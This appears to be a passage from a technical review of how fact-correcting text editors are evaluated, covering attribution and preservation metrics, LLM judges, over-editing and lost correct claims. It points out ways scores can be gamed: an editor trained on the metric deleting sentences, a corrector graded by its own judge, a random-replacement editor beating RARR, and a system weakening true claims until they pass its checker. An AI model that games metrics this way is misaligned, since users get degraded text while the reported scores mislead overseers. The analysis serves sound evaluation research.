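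The usual remedy is to combine the evidence before testing it. FIDES combines the snippets for each sentence. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counts a statement as supported if all its cited sources together entail it. For a supported statement, a citation counts as precise if its source alone entails the statement or if the other cited sources together do not.

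A statement can pass an entailment model's test with one source but fail when that source is joined with others, even though adding a source cannot logically remove support. Mody's code at first credited the single source in such cases. Correcting this changed the scores for 98 of 944 questions and lowered average citation precision from 0.56 to 0.51 on answers written from the full retrieved passages. The model could read only 512 tokens at once, so joining the sources may sometimes have cut off the passage that supported the statement.

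Other sentences need no source. "I agree" scores zero because no web page supports it, and "video games require electricity" might too. An editor trained to raise its score would learn to delete such sentences. Gao and colleagues also leave open how much of what a sentence implies needs support. For example, "John ate some of the cookies" suggests that he left some, though it doesn't strictly say so.

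A sentence can also get a perfect score when other evidence contradicts it, because one supporting snippet is enough. If an attribution report included both peach articles from RARR's search test, "California produces the most peaches" and "South Carolina produces the most peaches" would each get a perfect score. FactReasoner weighs contradicting evidence too, and in the earlier worked example it gave a probability of 0.32 to a claim that auto-AIS would score at 0.8.

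None of these scores measures whether the source is right, so GopherCite's answer about Red Bull and wings would pass. The "source" may also be a summary that the system itself generated. Mody tested systems that condense retrieved passages before a model writes a cited answer from them. One wrote summaries about 8% as long as the original text. Citations in the resulting answers had a precision of 0.86 when Mody checked them against the summaries, but 0.12 against the original passages.

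Mody calls this "attribution laundering". The true gap may be smaller or larger, because the measurement relied on an entailment model to match each summary to its original passage, and the model rejected any summary that needed several passages to support it. No human ratings confirm the figures, although a second entailment model also found a gap on 200 questions. RARR avoids the problem because its snippets come directly from web pages, but a system that summarised pages and then checked claims against the summaries would not avoid it.

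### When the corrector is also the grader

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use FactReasoner both to choose which of FactCorrector's rewrites to keep and to compute the scores they report. The scores can therefore rise even when the text has not improved.

Suppose rewriting has no real effect, but the grader scores half the rewrites 0.1 too high and the other half 0.1 too low. A system that keeps the first half and restores the originals for the rest will show an average gain of 0.05. Scoring the final texts again would remove purely random errors, but not a misreading that the model repeats every time. If a model takes a page about MeTV's repeats as evidence about the original broadcast, it will make the wrong edit and then mark it as correct.

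Two of their own checks avoid this problem, and both are less favourable to FactCorrector. One used 100 true claims that needed no correction, and a DeepSeek model judged whether each corrected version meant the same as the original. FactCorrector did better than RAC with one of three language models, tied with another, and did worse with the third. FactCorrector therefore has no consistent lead on this check, but this doesn't contradict the main results, because the check tests whether a method preserves the meaning of true claims and not whether it can fix errors.

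The other is the human check of 30 corrections, whose percentages work out to about 1.6 errors fixed and 1.2 correct claims lost per answer. Factual precision doesn't count those losses because it is calculated only from the claims that remain in the text.

An obvious precaution is to grade with a different model from the one that revised the text. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) lists bias towards a model's own output among the known faults of language models as judges, and calibrates its judges against human reviews. However, changing the model doesn't help with errors that most models share.

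### How well newer models judge support

The entailment model behind auto-AIS dates from 2022, and researchers have since tested many alternatives. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human labels. The table shows four of them on four sets of answers. Each figure is the probability that a supported sentence scores higher than an unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

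| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | HAGRID (long answers, short evidence) | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck (trained to check claims) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The general entailment model was the best of the eight on short claims but almost useless on LFQA, where counting shared words worked much better. Long answers alone don't explain the failure, since the same model did well on HAGRID. Ding and colleagues suspect the length of the evidence, which averaged about 320 words per passage in LFQA, but they could not isolate the cause. RARR's evidence is only four sentences long, and its entailment model, which is not one of the eight, was trained on more varied data. Both differences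 should help, but the LFQA result still shows that a scorer that works on one kind of text may be unreliable on another.

Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to act as a judge, did not show this collapse. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four datasets where Ding and colleagues tried it, but it cost roughly 100 times as much, and 15% of its outputs contained no usable score. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that a small specialised model was better than a large language model acting as judge at predicting whether people would judge a summary attributable to its article.

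Ding and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items independently. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between the models and the human labels. The human labels may be partly at fault, especially on ExpertQA, where every scorer did badly. But two models from different companies can agree for reasons other than both being right, so a second model is a weak check on the first. Adding more judges doesn't solve this problem. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote only averages the judges' individual thresholds, and that checking whether the result is right requires some human labels.

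The direction of the errors seems to have changed since 2022. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and cited pages, all from one long report. They had deliberately damaged about 60% of the claims, for example by changing "infinite" to "finite" in the definition of a Taylor series. Even for the subtlest kinds of damage, the models rejected at least 86% of the claims. Their main fault was rejecting claims that the cited page did support, which they did between 18% and 47% of the time, depending on the model.

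Price did not predict the models' accuracy, and their differences on factual support were within the margin of error. Six models drafted the reference labels, and a person settled the cases where they disagreed. On the 115 disputed cases about factual support, the six models each matched the final label between 43% and 67% of the time. Two of the six were also among the eight models tested, which may have inflated their scores.

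A judge that is too strict makes a text look worse than it is, and it also hides some of an editor's progress. If f is the share of supported sentences that the judge rejects, g the share of unsupported ones that it accepts, and t the true share with support, the measured score is

m = g + (1 − f − g) × t

Suppose a checker rejects 30% of supported claims (f = 0.30) and accepts 5% of unsupported ones (g = 0.05). A text with 80% of its claims supported then scores 57%. If editing raises the true figure to 90%, the score rises to 63.5%, so a gain of 10 percentage points is measured as 6.5 points.

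Ding and colleagues recommend comparing scorers on a hand-labelled sample of the text in question. Estimating f and g from the same sample would make it possible to solve the formula for t. Epidemiologists use this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only if the error rates are the same before and after editing, which is doubtful here because an editor often copies words from its snippets, and a judge may accept a sentence more readily when its wording matches the source.

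## Measuring what the edit preserved

Gao and colleagues calculate preservation from a rater's judgement of intent and a count of changed characters.

The rater compares the original passage x with the revision y and decides whether the revision keeps the original's intent completely, somewhat or not at all. Only "completely" earns credit, so the intent score is either 1 or 0. The character count uses the edit distance Lev(x, y), the same measure that RARR uses to reject large edits:

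similarity(x, y) = max { 1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0 }

preservation(x, y) = intent(x, y) × similarity(x, y)

The passage about noses is 170 characters long and its correction has an edit distance of 7, so the similarity is 1 − 7/170, or about 0.96. If the rater judges that the correction preserved the intent, the preservation score is also 0.96.

Similarity alone would miss some serious changes. One example in the raters' guidelines pairs a sentence giving the number of elected members in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, with one giving the number in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house. The sentences differ by eight of 60 characters, so their similarity is 0.87. But they are about different chambers, so the guidelines rate them "not at all similar", which makes the product 0.

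The table gives the average intent, similarity and preservation scores for RARR and two older systems, as percentages.

| | Factual answers | Reasoning chains | Dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | 90.0 / 89.6 / 83.1 | 92.6 / 89.9 / 84.6 | 95.6 / 80.2 / 78.1 |
| EFEC | 16.0 / 39.1 / 10.4 | 6.0 / 31.0 / 3.8 | 39.7 / 39.4 / 23.7 |
| LaMDA | 26.0 / 39.6 / 21.1 | 40.0 / 46.4 / 33.7 | 21.3 / 24.8 / 12.0 |

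One draft named the judge who headed India's seventh pay commission and gave the years it began work and reported. EFEC kept only the year the commission began work. The evidence fully supported EFEC's revision, but the rater gave it 0 for preservation. LaMDA replaced the draft with a chatty remark about minimum pay, beginning "I heard", and also got 0. RARR corrected the year of the report from 2016 to 2015 and kept everything else.

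The two measures partly agree. On factual answers, RARR's averages imply a similarity of about 92% where the intent survived and 65% where it did not. Gao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between the automatic and human preservation scores, compared with 0.74 for attribution. Edit distance therefore accounts for only about 38% of the variation in the human preservation ratings. The researchers still used edit distance alone when comparing search queries and model sizes, because it needs no raters.

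### A wrong figure costs nothing

The guidelines told raters to compare the type and amount of information in the two passages and to ignore factual differences. One example pairs two passages about Britain's National Health Service. The first gives the service's 2017/18 budget as £176.5 billion, and the second gives it as £118 billion. The guidelines rate the pair "very similar" because both explain how the country pays for the service and give the size of its budget.

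This rule makes sense because a successful correction changes a fact, and raters who penalised factual differences would penalise the edits that the system is supposed to make. Gao and colleagues rely on the attribution score to assess the facts, but it only measures whether a snippet supports the new version. When RARR wrongly changed NBC to MeTV in the passage about *In the Heat of the Night*, it altered four characters and kept the same kind of information, so neither preservation measure would register the mistake. The attribution score might miss it too, because the retrieved page does name MeTV.

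The rubric is much stricter about background details. Two passages in the guidelines name the same owner of Reading Football Club, but one then discusses the club's vice-president and the other explains how the owner's family made its money. The guidelines rate them "somewhat similar", which counts as 0. An editor can therefore lose all credit for replacing one accurate detail with another, but almost none for replacing a correct budget with a wrong one.

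### What edit distance misses

Edit distance treats every character alike. Suppose an editor changed the third sentence about noses to "This is not to prevent a buildup of mucus." That adds four characters and reverses the meaning, but the similarity is 0.98, higher than for the real correction. Changing "This is to prevent" to "This is done in order to prevent" adds 14 characters without changing the meaning, but the similarity falls to 0.92. A rater who followed the instruction to ignore factual details might not object to the added "not" either.

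The measure also doesn't account for how sentences depend on each other. When RARR corrects the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from 5 to 4, it changes one character out of 147, so the similarity is 0.99 even though the passage's conclusion no longer follows. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance cannot detect a lost rhyme or pun, and they wanted future measures to cover logical coherence. Edit distance also gives little weight to changes in tone and hedging, since replacing "roughly" with "exactly" changes only five characters.

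### Comparison with a reference correction

If someone has already written a correct version to serve as a reference, SARI can compare the editor's version with it. Thorne and Vlachos took this metric from research on sentence simplification. It scores the kept, added and deleted words separately against the reference, then averages the three scores.

In their example, the original text is "France is in South America" and the reference is "France is in Europe". Counting single words, an editor that writes "France is a republic" keeps two of the three words it should keep and no wrong ones, which gives 0.80. It adds nothing from the reference, which gives 0. Two of the three words it deletes should be deleted, which gives 0.67. The average is 0.49.

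"France is a European country" corrects the error, but it also scores 0.49 because "European" and "Europe" count as different words. The full version of SARI also compares longer phrases, but it doesn't distinguish between the two answers either. With a single reference, a good correction in different words can score no better than an edit that changes the subject.

Thorne and Vlachos found that SARI correlated strongly (0.91) with raters' judgements of whether a claim had been corrected. The correlation was 0.93 for the part of SARI that measures kept words and 0.79 for the part that measures added words. Correlations this high almost certainly compare average scores for whole systems, so they show that SARI can rank editors but not that it can judge a single edit. The result for kept words also reflects the systems they tested, which often failed by erasing too much of the claim.

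### Whether the text still does its job

A simpler test is to use the edited text for its original purpose. Gao and colleagues gave PaLM each question from Natural Questions with the edited answer and asked it to extract a short answer. Accuracy rose by roughly 5% after RARR's edits. The same kind of test on reasoning chains showed the drop of up to 2.6% mentioned earlier.

This test needs no reference correction, but it measures preservation and correctness together. Accuracy can rise because the editor fixed the one fact needed to answer the question, regardless of what happened to the rest of the passage. EFEC's single sentence about the pay commission would pass if the question were when the commission began.

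### True claims that should stay as they are

Preservation is easier to measure when the text needs no correction, because any change of meaning is then a mistake. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured it this way on 100 true claims from the CONFLICTS dataset. Each claim has both supporting and conflicting passages, so an editor has to resist misleading evidence.

The first number in each table cell is word overlap with the original, measured by ROUGE on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is the share of claims whose meaning the edit preserved, according to the DeepSeek judge.

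| Corrector | Mixtral | Llama | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCorrector | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| RAC | 0.54 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.73 |
| CRITIC | 0.14 / 0.41 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.15 / 0.20 |
| No search | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.19 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.17 |
| One search | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.21 / 0.06 | 0.42 / 0.13 |

The two numbers measure different faults. With Mixtral, FactCorrector and RAC each kept the meaning of 87 claims, but RAC's overlap was much lower, so it had reworded many claims it should have left alone. With Llama, FactCorrector changed the meaning of 40 true claims.

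The one-search corrector kept the meaning of only 6 to 13 claims, even though it matched FactCorrector's average gain in precision on biographies. A gain in precision is therefore little evidence that an edit preserved the original meaning. The one-search corrector's prompt restricts it to the search results, so it may be writing a new answer each time, and some of the differences are probably added facts rather than errors. As with abstention rates, an editor that never changed anything would get a perfect preservation score.

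### The smallest edit that works

Texts with errors are harder to score, because edit distance penalises necessary changes as well as unnecessary ones. The ideal correction to the passage about noses scores 0.96, and the ideal correction to a passage with five errors would score lower. A fairer measure would count only the changes beyond the smallest correct edit, but that edit is unknown for most texts.

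Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by studying computer code. They took 400 short Python functions that worked, put one or two small bugs in each, and asked models to repair them. The smallest repair is to undo the bugs, which in half of the tasks means changing a single token (a name, number or symbol). For a broken function C, its smallest repair G and the model's repair M, they calculated

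excess(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where d is the edit distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer version. By this measure, the correction about noses would have an excess of 0.

The models over-edited by default. Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, repairs that passed the functions' tests had an average excess of 0.195, so a typical repair changed roughly a fifth of the function unnecessarily. For one bug that needed a one-line change, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Models that coded well could still over-edit. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort repaired 82% of the functions with an average excess of 0.30, while Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 91% with an excess of 0.07.

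Zhu and colleagues then added a prompt instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess fell to 0.131, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. More reasoning reduced over-editing in some models and increased it in others.

Developers mostly agreed with the measure. Three of them compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. When a majority judged one repair more faithful to the original, that repair had the lower excess 97% of the time. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, one annotator found unnecessary changes in 79, valid alternative fixes in 17, and four unclear cases.

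Models probably over-edit prose as well as code. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if the task were to produce robust code, when the user wanted a local repair. A model asked to correct a paragraph could similarly try to improve the writing, and an instruction to keep the original wording is easy to try.

These numbers do not apply directly to editing prose, though. The functions averaged about ten lines, the bugs were deliberate, and the models did not have to search for evidence. Code also comes with tests, which give some assurance that a long repair works as well as a short one. Still, of 530 working repairs with very high excess, 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects in ways the tests did not catch. Prose has no such tests, and the smallest edit can also be the wrong one, as in the example of Homer Simpson's fingers.

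In *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for prose. They put errors into Chinese paragraphs about current affairs, finance, law and medicine, with at most one factual error in each, and gave the editing models access to web search. On paragraphs with only a factual error, GLM-4.7 made the right correction 78% of the time, but only 53% of its edits matched one that the annotators had marked. It made about one and a half edits for every real error. Without search, it corrected 38% of the errors, and 24% of its edits were right.

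GLM-4.7's precision was higher, at 72%, on paragraphs that also contained language errors. Kai and colleagues found more generally that precision falls as the text gets cleaner. An editor that looks precise on a text full of mistakes may therefore make mostly unnecessary changes to a good draft. Some of the unmatched edits may be acceptable alternatives, as in the code study.

### Changes in voice and argument

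Counting unnecessary edits doesn't show how they change a text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. An expert had commented on each first draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general revision to correcting only the grammar.

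Even when told to make minimal edits, the models increased adjective use by 40–87% and reduced pronoun use by 31–56%. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

Some edits also changed the argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which contradicts the new reason.

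The expert comments may have caused some of these changes, because the experts requested better claims and evidence while the prompt specified minimal edits. But the students had the same comments and changed much less. Research-and-revise systems usually edit model-written text, which has less personal voice to lose but can still contain hedges and arguments that an editor could damage.

### Can a model judge whether the meaning survived?

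Edit distance barely changes when an edit drops a "perhaps", so the obvious alternative is to have a language model compare the two versions, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did on CONFLICTS. Kaliutau (2026) tested how well this works in *Same Change, Different Meaning*. He changed the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example from "often" to "always" or from "roughly" to "exactly", then had a model reword everything except the altered sentence. Four models, including Gemma, which had also done the rewording, judged whether each version kept the original's meaning, and they should have rejected every one.

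The table shows how many the judges wrongly approved. For the last column, the judges also had a checklist for spotting changes in certainty, frequency, scope and similar features.

| Judge | One change only | Rest reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
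| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Rewording the rest of the passage made every judge more lenient, even though the altered sentence was the same in both versions. The judges sometimes detected the change and approved it anyway. For example, one altered sentence claimed that people always confuse familiarity with understanding, where the original had said "often". DeepSeek rejected the passage when this was the only change. When the surrounding text had new wording too, DeepSeek approved the passage and described the change as minor.

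A judge like this would score editors that rewrite whole answers higher than editors that make one small change, which is the opposite of what a preservation score should do. The CONFLICTS results may be less affected, because each claim is so short that it has little other text to reword.

The checklist removed most false approvals, but it may make judges too strict. With it, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages whose only change was a harmless heading. Kaliutau did not test complete rewordings that kept the meaning, so nobody yet knows how many sound edits the checklist would reject.

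## The trade-off between support and preservation

To rank editors, Gao and colleagues combine attribution and preservation into one number, F1AP. It is the harmonic mean of the attribution score A and the preservation score P:

F1AP = 2AP / (A + P)

F1AP is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation, so it is never more than twice the lower score, and excellent attribution cannot make up for very poor preservation. An editor that replaced every passage with a retrieved page would have an attribution of 100 and a preservation of 0, so its F1AP would be 0. An editor that changed nothing would score much higher, because its preservation would be 100 and its attribution would be the same as the original drafts', which is rarely 0.

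Three real editors fall between these extremes on the draft about India's seventh pay commission. The evidence supports the first of the draft's two sentences but contradicts the date in the second. The table gives the raters' scores as percentages, and the last column is calculated with the formula.

| Version | Attribution | Preservation | F1AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 50 | 100 | 66.7 |
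| EFEC | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| LaMDA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RARR | 100 | 100 | 100 |

EFEC and LaMDA both score 0, although a reader could rely on the one sentence that EFEC kept. The original draft scores higher than both, even with its wrong date.

### Editing compared with doing nothing

The next table gives the main results from human raters, with 150 passages of each kind. Each cell shows attribution after editing, preservation, and F1AP.

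| | Factual answers | Reasoning chains | Dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | 43.4 / 83.1 / 57.0 | 31.5 / 84.6 / 45.9 | 28.3 / 78.1 / 41.5 |
| EFEC | 48.3 / 10.4 / 17.1 | 51.7 / 3.8 / 7.1 | 48.7 / 23.7 / 31.9 |
| Unedited, RARR's evidence | 35.4 / 100 / 52.3 | 24.5 / 100 / 39.4 | 13.2 / 100 / 23.3 |
| LaMDA | 30.4 / 21.1 / 24.9 | 27.0 / 33.7 / 30.0 | 27.1 / 12.0 / 16.6 |
| Unedited, LaMDA's evidence | 18.3 / 100 / 30.9 | 15.8 / 100 / 27.3 | 16.0 / 100 / 27.6 |

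The two unedited rows, which are not in the paper, combine its attribution scores from before editing with a preservation score of 100. There are two because LaMDA retrieved its own evidence, while EFEC used the evidence RARR retrieved.

RARR is the only editor that beats the unedited text on all three kinds of passage. It gains less than five points on factual answers, 6.5 on reasoning chains and 18.2 on dialogue replies. On factual answers, it leads EFEC by 40 points. EFEC has the highest attribution for all three kinds, but it scores below the unedited text on factual answers and reasoning chains. LaMDA scores below the unedited text on factual answers and dialogue replies.

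Gao and colleagues say they ran the comparison mainly to show that the older systems weren't designed for this task. The unedited rows are stronger evidence of this than the published table.

RARR also falls below the baseline on news summaries. By the automatic scores, its attribution dropped from 18.3 to 16.9 and its preservation was 92.9, giving an F1AP of 28.6, compared with 30.9 for the unedited summaries. LaMDA got almost the same F1AP, 28.4, but by rewriting the summaries to be about something else. The unedited summaries score only 18.7 against LaMDA's evidence, so changing the subject raised the score by nearly ten points. This can happen because the automatic version of F1AP measures preservation by character similarity alone, whereas a human rater who noticed the new subject would have given the rewrite 0.

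Research on other kinds of editing sometimes includes the unedited text as a baseline. *Reviser* (2026) describes a small language model that edits a draft by moving a cursor and changing words, and compares it with copying the draft unchanged. On sentences that needed more neutral wording, copying scored 69.1 on SARI, two sizes of the new model scored 66.5 and 68.7, and two ordinary rewriting models scored 49.0 and 57.2. Without the copying baseline, the new model would have appeared to win clearly on this task. Both kinds of model beat copying on grammar, but none of the models tested beat it on another benchmark, IteraTeR.

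### What a point of attribution is worth

Under the harmonic mean, the amount of preservation that a one-point gain in attribution can offset depends on how well the sources supported the original draft. The dialogue replies started with an attribution score of 13.2, so an editor that raised it by one point could lose 35 points of preservation and still match the unedited text. The same gain offsets a loss of about seven points for the factual answers, which started at 35.4, and just over one point for a text that started at 90.

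F1AP penalizes heavy rewriting least when the draft has little support, which is how EFEC could lose three-quarters of the preservation score on dialogue replies and still score higher than the unedited draft. It's hard to see why a reader would want this. Support is often low because the text expresses opinions or concerns little-known people, and in these cases a rewrite is most likely to lose something that the search could not check.

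The same arithmetic makes F1AP much harder to improve when the draft is already good. If sources already support 90% of a text, leaving it alone scores 94.7. An editor that raised support to 95% would have to keep preservation above 94.5 to score higher. Drafts from current models are usually better supported than PaLM's were, so an editor now has less to gain and can more easily do harm.

The scoring also has a loophole, because Gao and colleagues average attribution and preservation separately over all the passages before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose an editor corrected nothing, but replaced a random 40% of the passages with a retrieved page each and left the other 60% alone. On factual answers, its average attribution would be 61.2 and its preservation 60, for an F1AP of 60.6. Its F1AP would be 57.2 on reasoning chains and 53.3 on dialogue replies. All three scores beat RARR's.

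No real editor works like this, but the example shows that a good average can come from a mixture of ruined and untouched passages. Calculating F1AP for each passage before averaging would prevent this, because every replaced passage would score 0.

### PURR and its classes of edit

Chen and colleagues tested PURR on the same passages but used only automatic scores, so their results cannot be compared with the human scores above. The cells again show attribution after editing, preservation and F1AP. The unedited row uses the starting scores reported for RARR and EFEC. PURR's starting scores are slightly different and would give F1AP values of 61.9, 53.9 and 28.8.

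| | Factual answers | Reasoning chains | Dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURR | 59.8 / 91.0 / 72.2 | 47.1 / 92.0 / 62.3 | 33.0 / 85.8 / 47.7 |
| RARR | 53.8 / 89.6 / 67.2 | 44.6 / 89.9 / 59.6 | 28.7 / 80.1 / 42.2 |
| EFEC | 63.9 / 39.6 / 48.5 | 58.2 / 31.0 / 40.4 | 47.2 / 39.0 / 42.7 |
| Unedited | 44.7 / 100 / 61.8 | 37.2 / 100 / 54.2 | 18.4 / 100 / 31.1 |

PURR beats RARR on both attribution and preservation for all three kinds of text. RARR therefore had not reached the point where an editor can improve one only by giving up some of the other.

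EFEC scores much higher on automatic evaluation than with human raters. On factual answers, its F1AP is 48.5 on automatic evaluation and 17.1 with human raters, and on dialogue replies its automatic score is slightly higher than RARR's. Almost all of the difference between the automatic and human scores arises because only the human raters judge whether an edit preserves the original text's intent, which EFEC's one-sentence summaries usually fail to do.

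Chen and colleagues also classified the edits to the 150 factual answers by attribution score (from 0 to 1) before and after editing.

| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
| Good | Attribution rises by more than 0.3 and preservation is above 0.7 |
| Bad | Attribution falls by more than 0.1 |
| Unnecessary | A bad edit to a passage whose attribution was already above 0.9 |
| Huge | Preservation is below 0.5 |

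EFEC made huge edits to most passages and few good edits. RARR made far fewer huge edits but sometimes lowered attribution. PURR almost never made huge edits and made more good edits than the other two.

These classes apply to single passages, so an editor can't do well by ruining some and leaving the rest alone. The random editor in the example above would make no good edits. But the thresholds can also exclude good edits. Attribution is an average over sentences, so correcting one sentence out of four can raise it by at most 0.25. The correction to the four-sentence passage about noses could therefore never count as good, even though it is nearly ideal. An edit that raises attribution by 0.2 and changes hardly anything belongs to no class.

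### How much of the conflict is avoidable

Gao and colleagues estimated how much change full support requires by editing 30 of the factual answers by hand until they judged them completely attributable. The edited answers had a preservation score of 88, which gives an F1AP of 93.6.

RARR changed about as much text as the human editors did. Its revisions of factual answers had an average character similarity of 89.6, but raters found full support for only 43.4% of their sentences. The human editors achieved far more support, so most of RARR's trouble on this kind of text came from imperfect tools: RARR missed or misread evidence and changed the wrong things. Chen and colleagues' error analysis suggests the same, tracing about 80% of PURR's worst-supported answers to the questions and the search. Similarly, in code repair, Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 combined a high rate of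 working repairs with small edits.

The ceiling is only a rough estimate. Gao and colleagues judged their own edits, the sample was small, and they did not repeat the exercise for reasoning chains or dialogue. The ceiling also depends on the drafts, because a better draft needs fewer changes. The 12 points of lost preservation mostly reflect corrected errors rather than damage.

### Where the conflict is real

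Better tools would not help with a passage that rests on a false premise. The passage about removing edges from a complete graph needs a new argument, which would preserve almost none of the original text. If the passage's attribution score were 20 before editing, leaving it unchanged would score 33.3, while a correct and fully supported replacement would score close to 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measures heavily penalise the large changes such a passage needs.

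Opinions raise a different problem. One of PaLM's explanations, written for a question from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, begins by describing what scary music sounds like "to me". No source can support that, so an editor can raise attribution only by removing or replacing it. RARR left these explanations almost unchanged, with a preservation score of 97.2, and raised attribution only from 18.5 to 18.9. LaMDA doubled attribution to 40.1 but kept only 31.2% of the text, measured by character similarity. LaMDA has the higher F1AP, 35.1 to RARR's 31.7, but a reader who asked for an informal explanation might well prefer RARR's version.

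A claim can also be true but missing from the sources the system searches. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked medical answers against four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. The claims their system flagged as wrong included 18 that another source supported and the guidelines did not directly contradict. The system weakened 11 of them until they passed its checker. The weaker versions are easier to defend, but they tell the doctor less. Searching more sources would help with some of these claims. With a fixed collection, the editor has to choose between keeping a true claim without support and losing part of it.

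### Wrong claims fixed, right claims lost

Edit distance and intent ratings can't show whether an editor is losing correct information. Two studies from 2026 counted this directly, claim by claim.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had annotators compare 30 answers from VELI5 with FactCorrector's corrections. Each answer contained an average of 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones.

| Incorrect claims | | Correct claims | |
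|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 67.4% | Preserved | 60.9% |
| Not corrected, or corrected wrongly | 26.4% | Partially preserved | 9.2% |
| Overcorrected | 3.3% | Not preserved | 27.7% |
| Invalid | 2.9% | Invalid | 2.3% |

In a typical answer, the correct claims that FactCorrector left intact and the wrong ones it fixed total just over four. On the points the draft raised, the corrected answer therefore has about as many correct claims as the draft did. It improves on the draft by having fewer wrong claims and by including any new material the correction adds.

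The relevance ratings did not reflect the loss. Annotators rated 90% of the original answers and 96.7% of the corrections fully relevant to the question. The percentages for claims are averages over only 30 answers, which varied widely, so each percentage could easily be off by more than ten points. VELI5's deliberate errors may also have led to heavier rewriting than a normal draft would need.

Masimov and colleagues' system rewrites an answer only when its checker has flagged a claim, and can repeat this up to three times. GPT-5.4 wrote and corrected the answers, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked them. The researchers audited every flagged claim by hand, and a doctor confirmed the real errors. The table shows what happened to the two largest groups of claims, after merging repeats of the same claim.

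| Outcome | 59 real errors | 75 correct claims flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged, or mixed results | 8 | 13 |

The system fixed 64% of the real errors, close to FactCorrector's rate. It also turned a fifth of the correct claims that were wrongly flagged into errors and weakened almost another quarter of them. As a share of all correct claims, these losses are much smaller than FactCorrector's, because the checker accepted 14,274 claims across all the runs and flagged only 606. Editing only the claims that fail a check protects most of the text, provided that the rewrite doesn't change the rest.

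Masimov and colleagues report that the correction itself introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors (35%) in the final answers. The 49 exclude errors that the checker never flagged. When the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, five were wrong, from which the researchers estimate that about 450 of all accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range from 95 to 963. Missed errors are therefore a much bigger problem than the 17 introduced by editing. Because the count leaves them out, the reported rate of 1.7% of final answers with genuine errors is also too low.

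### Alternatives to one combined score

Gao and colleagues suggest that attribution and preservation may not deserve equal weight in every application, and give conversation as an example. The usual way to add a weight to a harmonic mean is

Fβ = (1 + β²)AP / (β²A + P)

With β = 1, this is F1AP. A larger β gives preservation more weight relative to attribution. The table shows the human scores recalculated with three weights.

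| | β = 0.5 (favours attribution) | β = 1 | β = 2 (favours preservation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers: RARR | 48.0 | 57.0 | 70.2 |
| Factual answers: EFEC | 27.9 | 17.1 | 12.3 |
| Factual answers: unedited | 40.7 | 52.3 | 73.3 |
| Dialogue replies: RARR | 32.4 | 41.5 | 57.8 |
| Dialogue replies: EFEC | 40.2 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Dialogue replies: unedited | 16.0 | 23.3 | 43.2 |

RARR comes first on both factual answers and dialogue replies when attribution and preservation are weighted equally. On factual answers, it loses to the unedited text once preservation counts for more, and EFEC wins on dialogue replies once attribution counts for more. Equal weighting is itself a choice, and any weighting is useful only if someone sets it for a particular use before seeing the results.

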